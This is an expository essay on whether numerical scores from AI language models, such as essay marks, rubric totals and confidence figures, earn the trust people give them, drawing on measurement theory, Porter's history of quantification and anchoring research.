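# Numerical scores and the authority of AI model judgments

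## What a model's score is, and when its authority is unearned

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can both write and assess text. Teachers use them to mark essays, employers to screen applicants, and AI developers to compare the answers of other models. The models often give their assessments as numbers, such as a mark out of ten, a total on a list of criteria, or a stated confidence of 85%. Critics suspect that people trust a numerical judgment more than they would trust the same judgment in words, and more than its accuracy warrants.

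Suppose a student writes an essay arguing that cities should make buses free, and a teacher asks a model to assess it. The model might give a score, such as "7.8 out of 10", or a written comment: "The case is clear and well organised, but the claim that free buses reduce car traffic is based on a single city. The writer never explains who would pay."

The mark adds an overall verdict. The two sentences leave open whether the thin evidence is a serious fault or a minor one, and 7.8 settles that. It also puts the essay on one scale with the rest of the class, so the teacher can sort and average the marks and set a pass line. But nobody can tell from 7.8 that the traffic claim needs a second city. The decimal may also mislead readers. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, review evidence that listeners take round numbers as approximations and other numbers as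 exact. If that carries over to marks, 7.8 suggests a finer judgment than "about 8", whether or not the model can make one.

In *The signal is the ceiling*, Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) tested whether models could recover a rating from the prose written with it, using about 10,000 surveys in which baseball fans rated a game from 0 to 10 and wrote about it. They describe the rating as a verdict and the text as a record of whatever stood out. Their best set-up, reading only the text, came within one point of the fan's rating 69% of the time. Most of the large misses were too low, and they clustered where fans complained about queues or parking but had enjoyed the day. The fans' numbers therefore held information that their prose lacked, but the fans had been at the game. Whether a model's number holds anything beyond its prose depends on where the number came from.

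### Ratings, rubric totals and confidence figures

A *rating* expresses how good, severe or relevant something is, and the simplest way to get one from a language model is to ask for it. The model writes in tokens (words, pieces of words, digits). At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. An "8" given as a rating is picked the same way, and nothing in the procedure requires the model to count faults or compare the work with earlier examples.

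Researchers can also calculate a score from the model's token probabilities instead of using the typed answer. If the model puts 30% on "7", 60% on "8" and 10% on "9", the most likely token is 8, but the probability-weighted mean is 0.3 × 7 + 0.6 × 8 + 0.1 × 9 = 7.8. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that in 92 of 120 cases, the mean was better than the most likely token at picking the answer people preferred. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) uses the probability-weighted mean of the digits 1 to 5, without generating any text. Someone without access to the probabilities can approximate the mean by asking ten times and averaging the replies.

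Either way, a single number replaces a distribution. A model that puts 60% on "9" and 40% on "6" also averages 7.8, but its probability is split between an excellent essay and a middling one. *TrustJudge* (2025) criticises reporting only the most likely mark, because very different distributions then produce the same score. The mean keeps more information but, as the bus essay shows, it does not keep the spread. A narrow spread is not necessarily a good sign either. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write out its reasoning before marking, the standard deviation of its marks on one benchmark fell from about 10% of the scale to 4%, and accuracy using the mean mark fell slightly.

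A *rubric total* combines ratings on a list of criteria, each with its own points or weight. The teacher might give argument a weight of 4 and evidence and style 3 each. If the model awards 9, 6 and 8, the total is (36 + 18 + 24) / 10 = 7.8. The arithmetic is simple, but its inputs are ratings like any other, and somebody chose the weights. With a weight of 6 on evidence and 2 on each of the others, the same ratings give 7.0. One working example is AIPR, a tool that reviews scientific manuscripts. Its maker describes and tests it in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026). The model scores five qualities from 0 to 100, and a fixed formula combines them, with weights of 4 each for novelty and applicability, 2 for rigour, 1 for clarity and 0.5 for citations.

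A *confidence figure* is a number that a model or its interface gives as the chance that an answer is right. Suppose the teacher asks a chatbot whether a date in the bus essay is correct. The chatbot can type "yes, 85% sure", which is itself generated text. Software can instead divide the probability the model assigns to "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", as in *Auditing the Judge* (2026). If those probabilities are 0.51 for "yes" and 0.09 for "no", the result is 0.85. Software can also ask the question twenty times and report that seventeen replies agreed. These three methods measure different things, and none of the results is by definition the frequency with which such answers are right.

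### Where people meet them

Schools are one place where AI models score people's work. CoGrader, which claims in a press release to have more than 100,000 teachers as users, says its grader for Texas state tests came within one point of the official score on 98.3% of 1,764 responses (EdTech Chronicle, *CoGrader's Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point*, 2026). How impressive that is depends on the scale, because a one-point error is much larger out of 3 than out of 100. Some schools also use AI to rate soft skills as well as academic ones (The 74, *The schools turning to AI to rate students beyond standard grades*, 2026). Universities are also looking for ways to reduce their markers' workload, but research has found the models to be unreliable guides to performance (Times Higher Education, *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans*, 2026).

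The company Eightfold uses AI to score candidates from zero to five on how well they fit a job. *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool* (Kulp, 2026) reports a class action by applicants who want the right to see and correct the information held on them, as people can with credit reports. Eightfold rejects the allegations but does not dispute that the score exists.

AI reviews of research papers can come with or without a score. AIPR attaches a total score to its written review. The organisers of the 2026 AAAI conference, a large AI meeting, gave each of 22,977 papers an AI review with no score or recommendation (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026).

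AI developers probably depend on model scores more than anyone. They use *LLM judges*, language models that score or compare texts, answers or other models' outputs, where human assessment would be slow and expensive. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested seventeen of these judges and found that changing only the numerical scale could change the result. Anyone with a chatbot can also ask it for a mark or a percentage about anything.

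### Reliability, validity and calibration

*Reliability* is how consistent a score is when someone repeats the measurement or changes irrelevant details. If the model marks the bus essay five times and returns 7.8, 7.7, 7.9, 7.8 and 7.8, it is reliable on that essay. If it returns 6.4, 8.9, 7.8, 8.6 and 7.3, the average is still 7.8, but a student who gets only one of those marks could receive anything from 6.4 to 8.9. When Georgantas ran this kind of test on manuscripts, AIPR's total had a standard deviation of 0.7 points across repeated runs on the same paper, compared with 2.8 for a bare 0–100 rating from the same model using a one-paragraph prompt.

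Statisticians also express reliability as the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences in quality. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), a value of 0.7 means that 70% of the variance reflects such differences and 30% is measurement error. By convention, 0.7 is about the lowest value a tester should accept.

*Validity* is how far a score reflects the quality it is named after and supports the use people make of it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) explains that systematic error damages validity, while random error damages reliability. For example, a model might always give 8.4 to a padded 900-word essay and 6.9 to a tight 400-word one, even though experienced teachers prefer the shorter essay. The model's scores are perfectly repeatable, but they may be measuring length.

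Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turn this into two conditions. A valid judge keeps its verdict when an edit doesn't affect the relevant quality, and changes it when a small edit does. New formatting should leave the bus essay at 7.8, but cutting its only piece of evidence should change the score. The judges they tested did far better on the first condition than on the second.

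AIPR's elaborate rubric made its score four times steadier than a bare rating, but not clearly more valid. Georgantas compared both scores with decisions on 100 submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference. A randomly chosen accepted paper outscored a randomly chosen rejected one about 87% of the time with AIPR and 80% of the time with the bare rating, a difference that could be due to chance.

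A score can also be valid for one purpose and not for another. In a larger sample of 300 papers, the conference had rejected half overall but 90% of the fifth that AIPR scored lowest. This supports using the score to flag weak papers for a second look, which is all that Georgantas claims for it, but not to rank the best ones. Human reviewers' judgments are also an unreliable standard for comparison. The website *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*, which offers an AI reviewer, reports a correlation of only 0.41 between one human reviewer and another at ICLR (1 would mean identical rankings).

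*Calibration* is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and its observed accuracy. If a model marks 100 answers "80% sure" and 80 are right, the figure is calibrated at that level. If only 60 are right, the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Calibration doesn't apply to the 7.8, because that score is not a probability. Even a calibrated figure can be uninformative. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures don't help distinguish its good answers from its bad ones.

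### Deference and unearned authority

*Deference* is how far a person's final judgment moves towards the advice received. Psychologists measure it with a ratio called the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the teacher first gives the bus essay 6.0, then sees the model's 7.8 and settles on 6.9. The weight is (6.9 − 6.0) / (7.8 − 6.0) = 0.9 / 1.8 = 0.5. Staying at 6.0 would give 0, and adopting 7.8 would give 1. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes cases that this ratio handles poorly. If the teacher had started at 7.8, the denominator would be zero. Moving away from the advice gives a negative value, and overshooting it gives a value above 1. Researchers often clip these values to between 0 and 1, which can distort the average.

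People usually move their estimates less than halfway toward the advice they receive. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. Estimates shifted 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Bailey and colleagues treat 50% as the rational figure for well-meant, independent advice, because averaging two separate estimates usually improves accuracy.

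Experts can give a machine's figure more weight than that 30-odd per cent. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI estimate shown. In their second estimates, the experts gave the AI's number nearly as much weight as their own first estimate. Accuracy improved overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Deferring heavily to a model can therefore be a good policy even though it leads to some avoidable mistakes.

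How much someone should defer to an adviser depends on the adviser's record. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) models the weight a person gives to advice as w = r / (1 + r), where r is the adviser's perceived precision relative to the person's own. Precision is the inverse of variance, so an estimate that scatters less is more precise. If r is based on demonstrated rather than perceived precision, the formula gives the weight that the record supports, provided that the two estimates err independently and neither is systematically off.

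Suppose past essays show that the model is half as precise as the teacher. Then r = 0.5, w = 1/3, and the teacher should have moved from 6.0 to 6.6. The teacher moved to 6.9, and the extra 0.3 is *unearned authority*, meaning deference beyond what the number's demonstrated accuracy for that use would justify. If the model had been twice as precise as the teacher, w would be 2/3 and the teacher should have moved to 7.2, so 6.9 would have been too little deference. Participants in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* also deferred too little. Even with feedback after every trial, they favoured their own judgment and left on average 13% in accuracy gains unrealised.

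Under this definition, an experiment can test whether a score's authority is unearned. Comparing numbers with prose takes extra care because the two sentences about the bus essay contain no number to put in the formula. An experimenter has to give some teachers the sentences and others the 7.8, then compare how far the teachers' own marks move and whether those marks become more accurate.

Prose can sound more certain than it should. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Any reader who took the confident tone at face value gave the answers unearned authority, though the test did not measure how many readers would have believed them. Hedging is also imprecise, since people use and understand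 "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%.

There are three competing views about what numbers change. Historians and sociologists argue that people trust numbers where they suspect personal judgment. Psychologists point out that a figure pulls later estimates toward it, and that figures are easy to compare. Defenders of scoring reply that anyone can check a number against outcomes, which is often impossible with vague prose. They disagree about whether 7.8 sways readers more than the two sentences do, whether it measures the quality of the essay, and whether the remedy for a bad score is to withhold it or to test it properly.

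## The historical view: numbers win trust where personal judgment is suspect

In *Trust in Numbers*, the historian Theodore Porter (1995) argued that professions adopted strict numerical rules mainly under pressure from outsiders who no longer trusted their word. In his account, numbers mattered most where elites were weak and trust was scarce. He thought the main cause was missing from another explanation for the prestige of numbers, that economists, psychologists and civil servants copied measurement because it had succeeded in physics and other hard sciences. Wise, Morgan and colleagues, in *Ted's Numbers*, a collection of tributes to Porter, call his thesis "thoroughly counterintuitive" because it traces the appeal to numbers in modern democracies to the weakness of state bureaucracies.

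### How distrust turns judgment into rules

According to the historical argument, experts whom nobody challenges use figures but decide by judgment, and they make exceptions when a case seems to need one. When someone with the power to object, such as a rival agency or a legislature, suspects that this judgment is self-serving, the experts cannot prove that their private reasoning was honest. They can, however, bind themselves to a procedure that gives the same answer whoever carries it out, and they gain credibility because they have given up discretion.

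*Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996) gives tax as its simplest example. Governments write long, inflexible tax codes because taxpayers would soon suspect favouritism if officials decided what each citizen ought to pay. Porter allows that wise officials, "accountant-kings", might do a better job than the rules.

Porter uses "objective" here to mean "not subjective" rather than "true". A number is objective in this sense if it doesn't depend on who produced it, even if it is wrong. He calls quantification a "technology of distance" because it suits readers who are far from the people who did the work and have no personal reason to trust them.

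Porter's evidence comes from professions that faced similar demands with different results. In Victorian Britain, actuaries, the specialists who calculate insurance risks, kept their discretion. Some insurance companies had collected premiums and then failed before paying claims, and a parliamentary committee asked actuaries how the government could tell a sound company from an unsound one. The experienced actuaries replied that no fixed procedure could do it. *book review trust in numbers* (2024), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, quotes their warning that state rules might produce "uniform errors". Charles Ansell, who had argued similarly before another committee a decade earlier, feared that the post of government actuary would go to a brilliant young mathematician with no experience of the business. According to Jerome Ravetz's review of Porter's book, *In Numbers We Trust* (Issues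 in Science and Technology, 1997), the actuaries also said that too much openness would alarm the public, and they proposed private understandings with the government instead.

American accountants made much the same case in the 1920s and 1930s and lost. Their leaders argued that figures alone often mislead, and that investors should rely on professional interpretation instead. Regulators wanted standard categories because they feared that investors would otherwise lose confidence in company accounts. The profession created its own standards board to keep the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, from dictating everything. An accountant might still think a firm was in trouble, but the printed accounts would contain only the standard figures, not that opinion.

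French state engineers also faced pressure to turn their judgments about public works, such as which railways to fund, into rules that anyone could apply, but they successfully resisted. Porter's explanation, as Hagendijk summarises it in another review, is that they formed an elite firmly integrated into a centralised state. The engineers were highly mathematical and calculated a great deal, but they avoided replacing their own judgment with a calculation.

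### The Corps of Engineers and its ratio

The US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways, had less protection. According to the abstract of Porter's chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, people in the early twentieth century usually accepted the Corps' numbers on its authority alone, so it had little need for standard methods. In 1927 Congress ordered it to study all major American river basins. The National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004) notes that the resulting reports quantified benefits and costs to some extent, to discipline a growing programme. A 1936 law then required the Corps to find that benefits exceeded costs before any flood-control project could go ahead.

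The law required a ratio of benefits to costs above 1, but the ratio depended on many choices, such as the interest rate an engineer used to convert future benefits into present value. Suppose a dam costs $10 million to build and yields $600,000 in benefits every year for 50 years. At 3%, the benefits are worth about $15.4 million and the ratio is 1.54. At 6%, they are worth about $9.5 million and the ratio is 0.95, so the dam fails the test.

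Electricity companies and railways, which stood to lose business to public dams and canals, attacked choices like this one. They sent representatives to congressional hearings and made the Corps explain its sampling methods, freight forecasts and interest rates. They rarely won, but Porter thinks their questions made the agency's discretion very hard to defend.

Rival agencies caused more serious trouble. The Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the choice between them was to depend on whether the dam would bring more benefit through irrigation or through flood control. The agencies used different methods of counting, which gave contradictory results. The open fight lasted more than a decade. To prevent another, officials tried to agree on uniform methods, and they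 increasingly recruited academic economists to apply them. Porter (2007), in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality*, stresses that engineers were practising cost-benefit analysis before economists joined in.

The history of the Corps is better evidence for the thesis than the contrast between British actuaries and American accountants, who differed in country, period and legal system as well as in power. The Corps was one agency doing one kind of work. Its engineers were numerate throughout, and their methods became stricter after powerful opponents appeared.

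### Physicists, psychologists and the case for rules

Porter's last chapter describes high-energy physicists, who study the smallest particles of matter. Although their work is highly technical, Ravetz recounts that they decide which results to believe largely through detailed personal knowledge of one another, and that open publication and refereeing are secondary. This counts against the idea that rigour with numbers comes from scientific maturity, since the most advanced sciences should then depend most on formal rules.

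Statistical tests of significance entered psychology mainly through parapsychology and educational psychology. Parapsychologists needed all the evidence of objectivity they could get, because few people believed their claims. Mental testing helped schools sort very large numbers of pupils. Porter writes that it also strengthened school principals against teachers and eased the suspicions of parents who thought their child deserved promotion. He compares weak disciplines to "societies of strangers", in which informal ways of settling disagreements don't work well.

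Porter uses distrust to explain the insistence on fixed rules and the exclusion of opinion, not every use of numbers. He says that where there is money there will be figures, and that psychologists had good scientific reasons to use statistics on populations. He also doesn't think that people were always better off under expert discretion. In an interview with Adam Florin, in *The Greatest Number*, he considers a welfare office whose staff award benefits according to their own sense of who needs them. They might favour people close to them, and anyone who seemed different would suffer most, whereas rules enforce a kind of equality. The French social researcher Frédéric Le Play described the aristocratic alternative in 1885, when he wrote that a state with a hereditary ruling class doesn't really need statistics, because that class can govern almost by instinct.

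### What "mechanical" rules out

The ideal of a result free of personal judgment has its own history. Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison traced it in *Objectivity* (2007) through scientific atlases, the books of reference images from which botanists, anatomists and others learned what to look for. They found three ideals, which overlap in time.

In the eighteenth century, atlas makers aimed at *truth to nature*. A botanist would have an artist draw the typical plant, combining several specimens and leaving out defects such as an insect-eaten leaf. Identifying the typical form took a knowledgeable eye, and people accepted this use of judgment.

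From the middle of the nineteenth century, many scientists began to see that kind of improvement as a temptation. *Mechanical objectivity* meant recording the individual specimen, including any insect damage, by a procedure that kept out the observer's expectations. The British physicist Arthur Worthington had spent years drawing the splashes of falling drops as neat, symmetrical shapes. When photographs showed that real splashes were irregular, he realized he had been correcting them without noticing.

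In the twentieth century, *trained judgment* became respectable. A faithful X-ray can be useless to someone who doesn't know which shadow matters, so atlas makers again let experts select and interpret images. This time the experts relied on long practice and didn't claim to see an ideal type.

"Mechanical" in this sense therefore rules out choosing the nicest specimen, tidying the result, or making an exception because a case feels different. A mechanical procedure can still produce errors, as a badly focused camera does. A clerk who follows instructions exactly is also mechanical, so the term covers Porter's accountants and engineers as well as cameras.

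Practice did not always match the ideal. Karl Pearson, a founder of modern statistics, wrote that a scientist should strive for "self-elimination in his judgments", yet Porter told Florin that Pearson regarded even calculation as a professional art. Daston and Galison compare objectivity to "some improvised contraption soldered together out of mismatched parts". The journalist Vauhini Vara quoted that passage in an *Atlantic* article on how ChatGPT's maker approaches objectivity, according to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *ChatGPT's Self-Serving Optimism* (2025).

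### Putting different qualities on one scale

A rule-bound number usually has to combine things that have no common unit. In *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens call this *commensuration*, which means expressing different qualities as amounts of the same thing. Prices, cost-benefit ratios and school marks are all examples.

The bus essay's 7.8 combined a 9 for argument, a 6 for evidence and an 8 for style, with weights of 4, 3 and 3. An essay with a 6 for argument and a 9 for each of the others also gets (24 + 27 + 27) / 10 = 7.8. The two students get the same mark, although one needs to find more evidence and the other needs to learn to argue. The weights also mean that three extra points for argument make up for four lost points for evidence. A teacher who thinks that no amount of style can compensate for an invented source can't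 express that in a weighted average.

People sometimes object to the common scale itself. Espeland studied plans for the Orme Dam in Arizona, which would have flooded much of a Yavapai reservation. Many residents objected to putting any price on their land, even a higher one, because a price implies that money could replace it.

Because the number leaves out detail, people who know nothing about the essay can use it. Readers of the two sentences need to know something about the essay and what the teacher had asked for. A school board can average 7.8 with ten thousand other marks without having seen any of the essays. In Porter's terms, people at a distance need commensuration, while a teacher who has read the essay needs it least.

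### How people change when someone scores them

Scores also change the things they measure. Espeland and Michael Sauder call this *reactivity* and studied it in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) by interviewing administrators and faculty at American law schools. The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks these schools with a formula that at the time combined reputation surveys, students' admission test scores, job placement and resources.

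Espeland and Sauder describe two ways in which the rankings reshaped the schools. The first is a self-fulfilling prophecy. A school that slips a few places, perhaps because of a trivial difference in the data, may attract weaker applicants and lower reputation scores the next year, which makes the difference real. The second is commensuration, which placed schools with different purposes on a single scale and drew attention to the gaps between them. Administrators moved scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores. Some schools admitted weaker applicants to part-time programmes because the formula at the time excluded part-time students' test scores. The interviews cannot establish how much each school would have changed without rankings, but the use of the part-time loophole is hard to explain except as a response to them.

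A language model that marks essays could have the same effect. If students learned that it favoured length, they would pad their essays. Chehbouni and colleagues report that researchers have already designed attacks, including universal ones, that raise the scores given by a range of LLM judges. A score can therefore be inflated without improving the work, but this doesn't show how often anyone does it outside a laboratory.

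Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, find a related problem in the scores that AI systems receive on tests. In other industries, they argue, experts and affected groups first agree on a standard, and an evaluation then checks whether a product meets it. In AI, the evaluation comes first and takes the place of the standard. Companies that sell models also help design the tests, and because there is no agreement on which tests are appropriate, these companies can choose among them strategically. The resulting score hides these choices because it looks like a neutral measurement.

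### Does a language model's score fit the history?

The Corps' ratios carried authority partly because opponents could check them. A railway lawyer who thought the interest rate was too low could object and recalculate the ratio. A student who thinks a score of 7.8 is too low has much less to check. The model does calculate the score, using its weights, the numbers it acquired in training, to determine the probability of every token. But nobody can look up in those weights how many points an essay loses for relying on a single city. If the student asks the model for its reasons, the explanation it generates may not describe how it produced the 7.8.

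So a bare rating looks like the result of a rule, because it has a scale, a decimal and no visible author, but readers have no rule to inspect. In this sense it has only the appearance of mechanical objectivity. Readers may also give it the trust they have learned to give audited accounts and official statistics, but that is an inference from Porter's history. His cases end long before language models, and archives cannot show how a teacher reacts to a language model.

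Recent work on language models makes similar arguments. Crockett (2026), in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, describes an "illusion of objectivity" among scientists who imagine the models as oracles that extract neutral truths from data. Crockett argues that the models reflect the views of their engineers and of the people represented in their training data, and make those views harder to see. Companies also adjust their models without notice, which can change the output. Monika Jankowska, in *When models judge models*, draws on fieldwork in a Beijing computer science laboratory and argues that using models as judges moves judgment from people into a hidden layer of the system. Neither work tests experimentally how readers respond to scores.

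More direct evidence suggests that a model can produce a plausible score without following the stated criteria. Loru and colleagues compared six models' ratings of news outlets with experts' ratings and found that they often matched. They suggest, in a summary reprinted in *The illusion of judgment in LLMs* (Bownds, 2025), that the models may have relied on word associations and statistical patterns instead of applying the criteria. They call the result "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification. Chehbouni and colleagues cite similar work in which models often used their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt.

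*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes a test based on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o marked exam papers written by language models. Although GPT-4o was given the official evaluation criteria and the correct legal analysis, it scored every paper higher than the human committee did. The two roughly agreed about style and language, and differed most over the use of legal provisions and the flow of the argument. Someone who saw only the total score could not tell that the model had been lenient on the law.

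Others think the missing rule matters less. *Inspectable AI for Science* (2026) proposes treating AI systems like datasets and software, which researchers already document and version. Logs of what a model received and returned would let other people inspect its influence on a result, although the paper concedes that identical inputs may yield different outputs. For the bus essay, a log would show the student which model and instructions produced the 7.8, and would let someone run it again. That is more than the Victorian actuaries offered but less than the Corps had to provide, because the log still wouldn't show how many points the essay lost for missing evidence.

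The economists Mokski and Shleifer offer a more ambitious defence. Most records of human life are texts and images, which are too unstructured for statistical tests, while the available numbers are scarce and leave out nuance. The economists argue that language models can read this rich material, so researchers no longer have to choose between rigour and nuance. On this view, the model's number is data for a test and needs no authority of its own. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) partly supports this view. It reviews studies in which model scores came close to human ones on short answers, reading comprehension and essays, provided the criteria were explicit, but it warns that reliability outside such settings remains under-examined.

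Trusting a model because it agrees with human markers is different from trusting a rule that can be inspected. It resembles what British actuaries wanted when they asked Parliament to trust their experience. In Daston and Galison's terms, the model's 7.8 is arguably closer to trained judgment than to a photograph, because the model learns from enormous numbers of examples. The score is also close to an old meaning of "rule". In *Rules*, Daston shows that the word once meant a model for people to imitate with discretion. Jansen (2024) recounts in a review that this meaning held well into the eighteenth century and then flipped to its opposite. If this comparison is right, it is sensible to ask about the model's record, as people do with any experienced judge. But the score's numerical form encourages people to accept it without asking, as they would a photograph.

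The difference from the past is still one of degree. Few shareholders can read a set of audited accounts, as Porter points out, and accountants make many unacknowledged judgments while seeming only to calculate. Ravetz complains of people who "put faith in numbers just because they are numbers", and cites the calculations behind the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s. Readers trusted figures they couldn't check long before chatbots could supply them. But another expert could go through the accounts line by line and say where they went wrong, which isn't possible with a bare rating.

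A model's judgment may not need a number to win this kind of trust. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) criticises lawyers and judges who ask chatbots what a term in a contract or statute means, and who hope that models will assist or even replace judges in such tasks. Chatbots can answer such questions in prose. If part of a score's appeal is that no individual judge made the choice, a prose answer can have the same appeal, and the history explains trust in impersonal sources better than it explains a special trust in numbers.

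### From institutions to readers

Porter explains why organisations adopt numbers. The Corps calculated ratios because a law required them and railways contested them. The teacher who moved from 6.0 to 6.9 after seeing the model's 7.8 had no such law to follow and no opponent challenging the score. A critic can therefore accept the whole history and deny that it helps explain why the teacher changed the score.

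One reply is that the teacher works in an institution too. A parent may ask why the child got 6.0 when the software gave 7.8, and the teacher will have to justify the mark. Nobody is likely to ask why the teacher agreed with the software. Deferring then protects the teacher, much as retreating into standard methods protected the Corps. This explanation seems plausible for schools and hiring departments, but it predicts little deference when someone asks a chatbot for a mark in private. It also better explains why a teacher would report the software's mark than why the teacher would believe it.

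Habit could explain the private case. People grow up with exam results, credit scores and bank statements, and they learn that a figure normally has a procedure behind it. They might then expect the same of a figure produced without one. Porter's evidence is about agencies and professions, so it cannot establish this claim about how individuals think.

An experiment could test whether numbers get their authority from the rules that produce them. Every teacher in the study would see the same score of 7.8, but half would be told that it came from a published formula and half that a model generated it without one. If the rules matter, teachers in the first group should move their own judgments further towards 7.8. If both groups move equally far, the number itself is influencing them, and the explanation has to be psychological.

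## The psychological view: numbers anchor judgment and are easy to compare

Psychologists have found that numbers influence people even when they have no opponent to satisfy or rule to follow. People's estimates shift toward a number they saw beforehand, which is called *anchoring*. People also give a quality more weight in a choice when it is expressed as a number, which is called *quantification fixation*. Both effects appear in experiments that don't involve AI, so neither depends on beliefs about computers.

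### Wheels, dice and courtrooms

The best-known demonstration of anchoring is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25% in the group that started from 10 and 45% in the group that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

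The starting numbers were 55 points apart and the estimates 20 points apart, or about 36% as far. If the two groups would have given the same answers without the wheel, this figure is equivalent to the weight on advice. It is close to the 37% that Bailey and colleagues found for advisers described in neutral terms. The close match is partly luck, since Tversky and Kahneman reported one striking example and Bailey and colleagues averaged many studies. Even so, a number that everyone could see was random had about as much influence as ordinary advice.

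Irrelevant numbers can sway even experts working in their own field. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) describes studies in which experienced legal professionals chose a sentence after considering a sentencing demand. In one study the demand came from an irrelevant source, in another participants were told it was random, and in a third they produced it themselves by throwing dice. Their sentences moved toward the demand in all three studies, and expertise and experience did not reduce the effect.

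*Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes a similar experiment in which a computer science student played the prosecutor. For the same crime, judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered a demand of 12 months. This gap is again about a third of the difference between the two anchors.

Other laboratories have failed to reproduce many famous findings in psychology, but basic anchoring has held up well. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated studies of thirteen effects in 36 samples with 6,344 participants. For anchoring, they replaced the wheel with four questions from a 1995 study: the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born per day in the United States. Participants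 saw a number that was clearly too high or too low, then gave their own estimate.

The high and low groups differed by 1.17 to 2.42 standard deviations, depending on the question, and the difference was statistically significant in all 36 samples. The original study, which used a different design, found an average effect of 0.93. By contrast, the project found no sign that a glimpse of the American flag or of money shifted people's political views. The anchoring results do not isolate the effect of an arbitrary number, because participants could reasonably take a figure supplied by a researcher as a hint.

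### How a score might change a teacher's mark

Suppose the teacher sees the model's 7.8 before reading the bus essay. Psychologists disagree about how anchoring works, and their explanations differ on whether the score would change how the teacher reads the essay or only the final mark.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number and adjust, but stop too soon. In another of their experiments, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upward, but far too little.

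In later versions of this theory, people stop adjusting at the first value that seems plausible. If the teacher thinks any mark from 5.5 to 6.8 is fair for the essay, the teacher will give it 6.8 after seeing a score of 7.8 but 5.5 after seeing a score of 4, with the same opinion of the essay in both cases.

People with more time should then end up further from the anchor. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four preregistered studies (with plans recorded before data collection) involving 898 participants. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a hint that was about half or twice the true length. Their estimates averaged 1,567 km more with the high hints than with the low ones, but a two-minute limit on the task made no significant difference. Another study, which allowed only seven seconds for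 questions such as the top speed of a cat, also found strong anchoring and no effect of time. Across all four studies, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02.

This is a serious problem for the theory, but it does not refute it. In the river study, participants with a time limit answered faster but did not report feeling more rushed. In other experiments, participants who had to report their adjustments could describe moving away from the anchor step by step. Röseler and colleagues suggest that people may adjust back and forth, in which case extra time would not reliably move their answers further from the anchor.

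Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, argued that comparing something with a number brings to mind information that fits the number, and that people then base their estimate on that information. A teacher who wonders whether the bus essay deserves 7.8 might think of its clear structure and overlook its reliance on a single city. If so, the score should raise the mark and also make the teacher's written comments more favourable.

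The courtroom research supports this explanation. In a fourth study, Englich and colleagues found that incriminating arguments came to mind more easily after a high sentencing demand than after a low one. Tests with general-knowledge questions have been less favourable. Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*, had people compare something with a number and then name an example from the same category. If the comparison had brought matching information to mind, the examples should have matched the number, but they did not. FORRT's *The use of category and exemplar knowledge*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat an important early study of the theory and records it as a failure.

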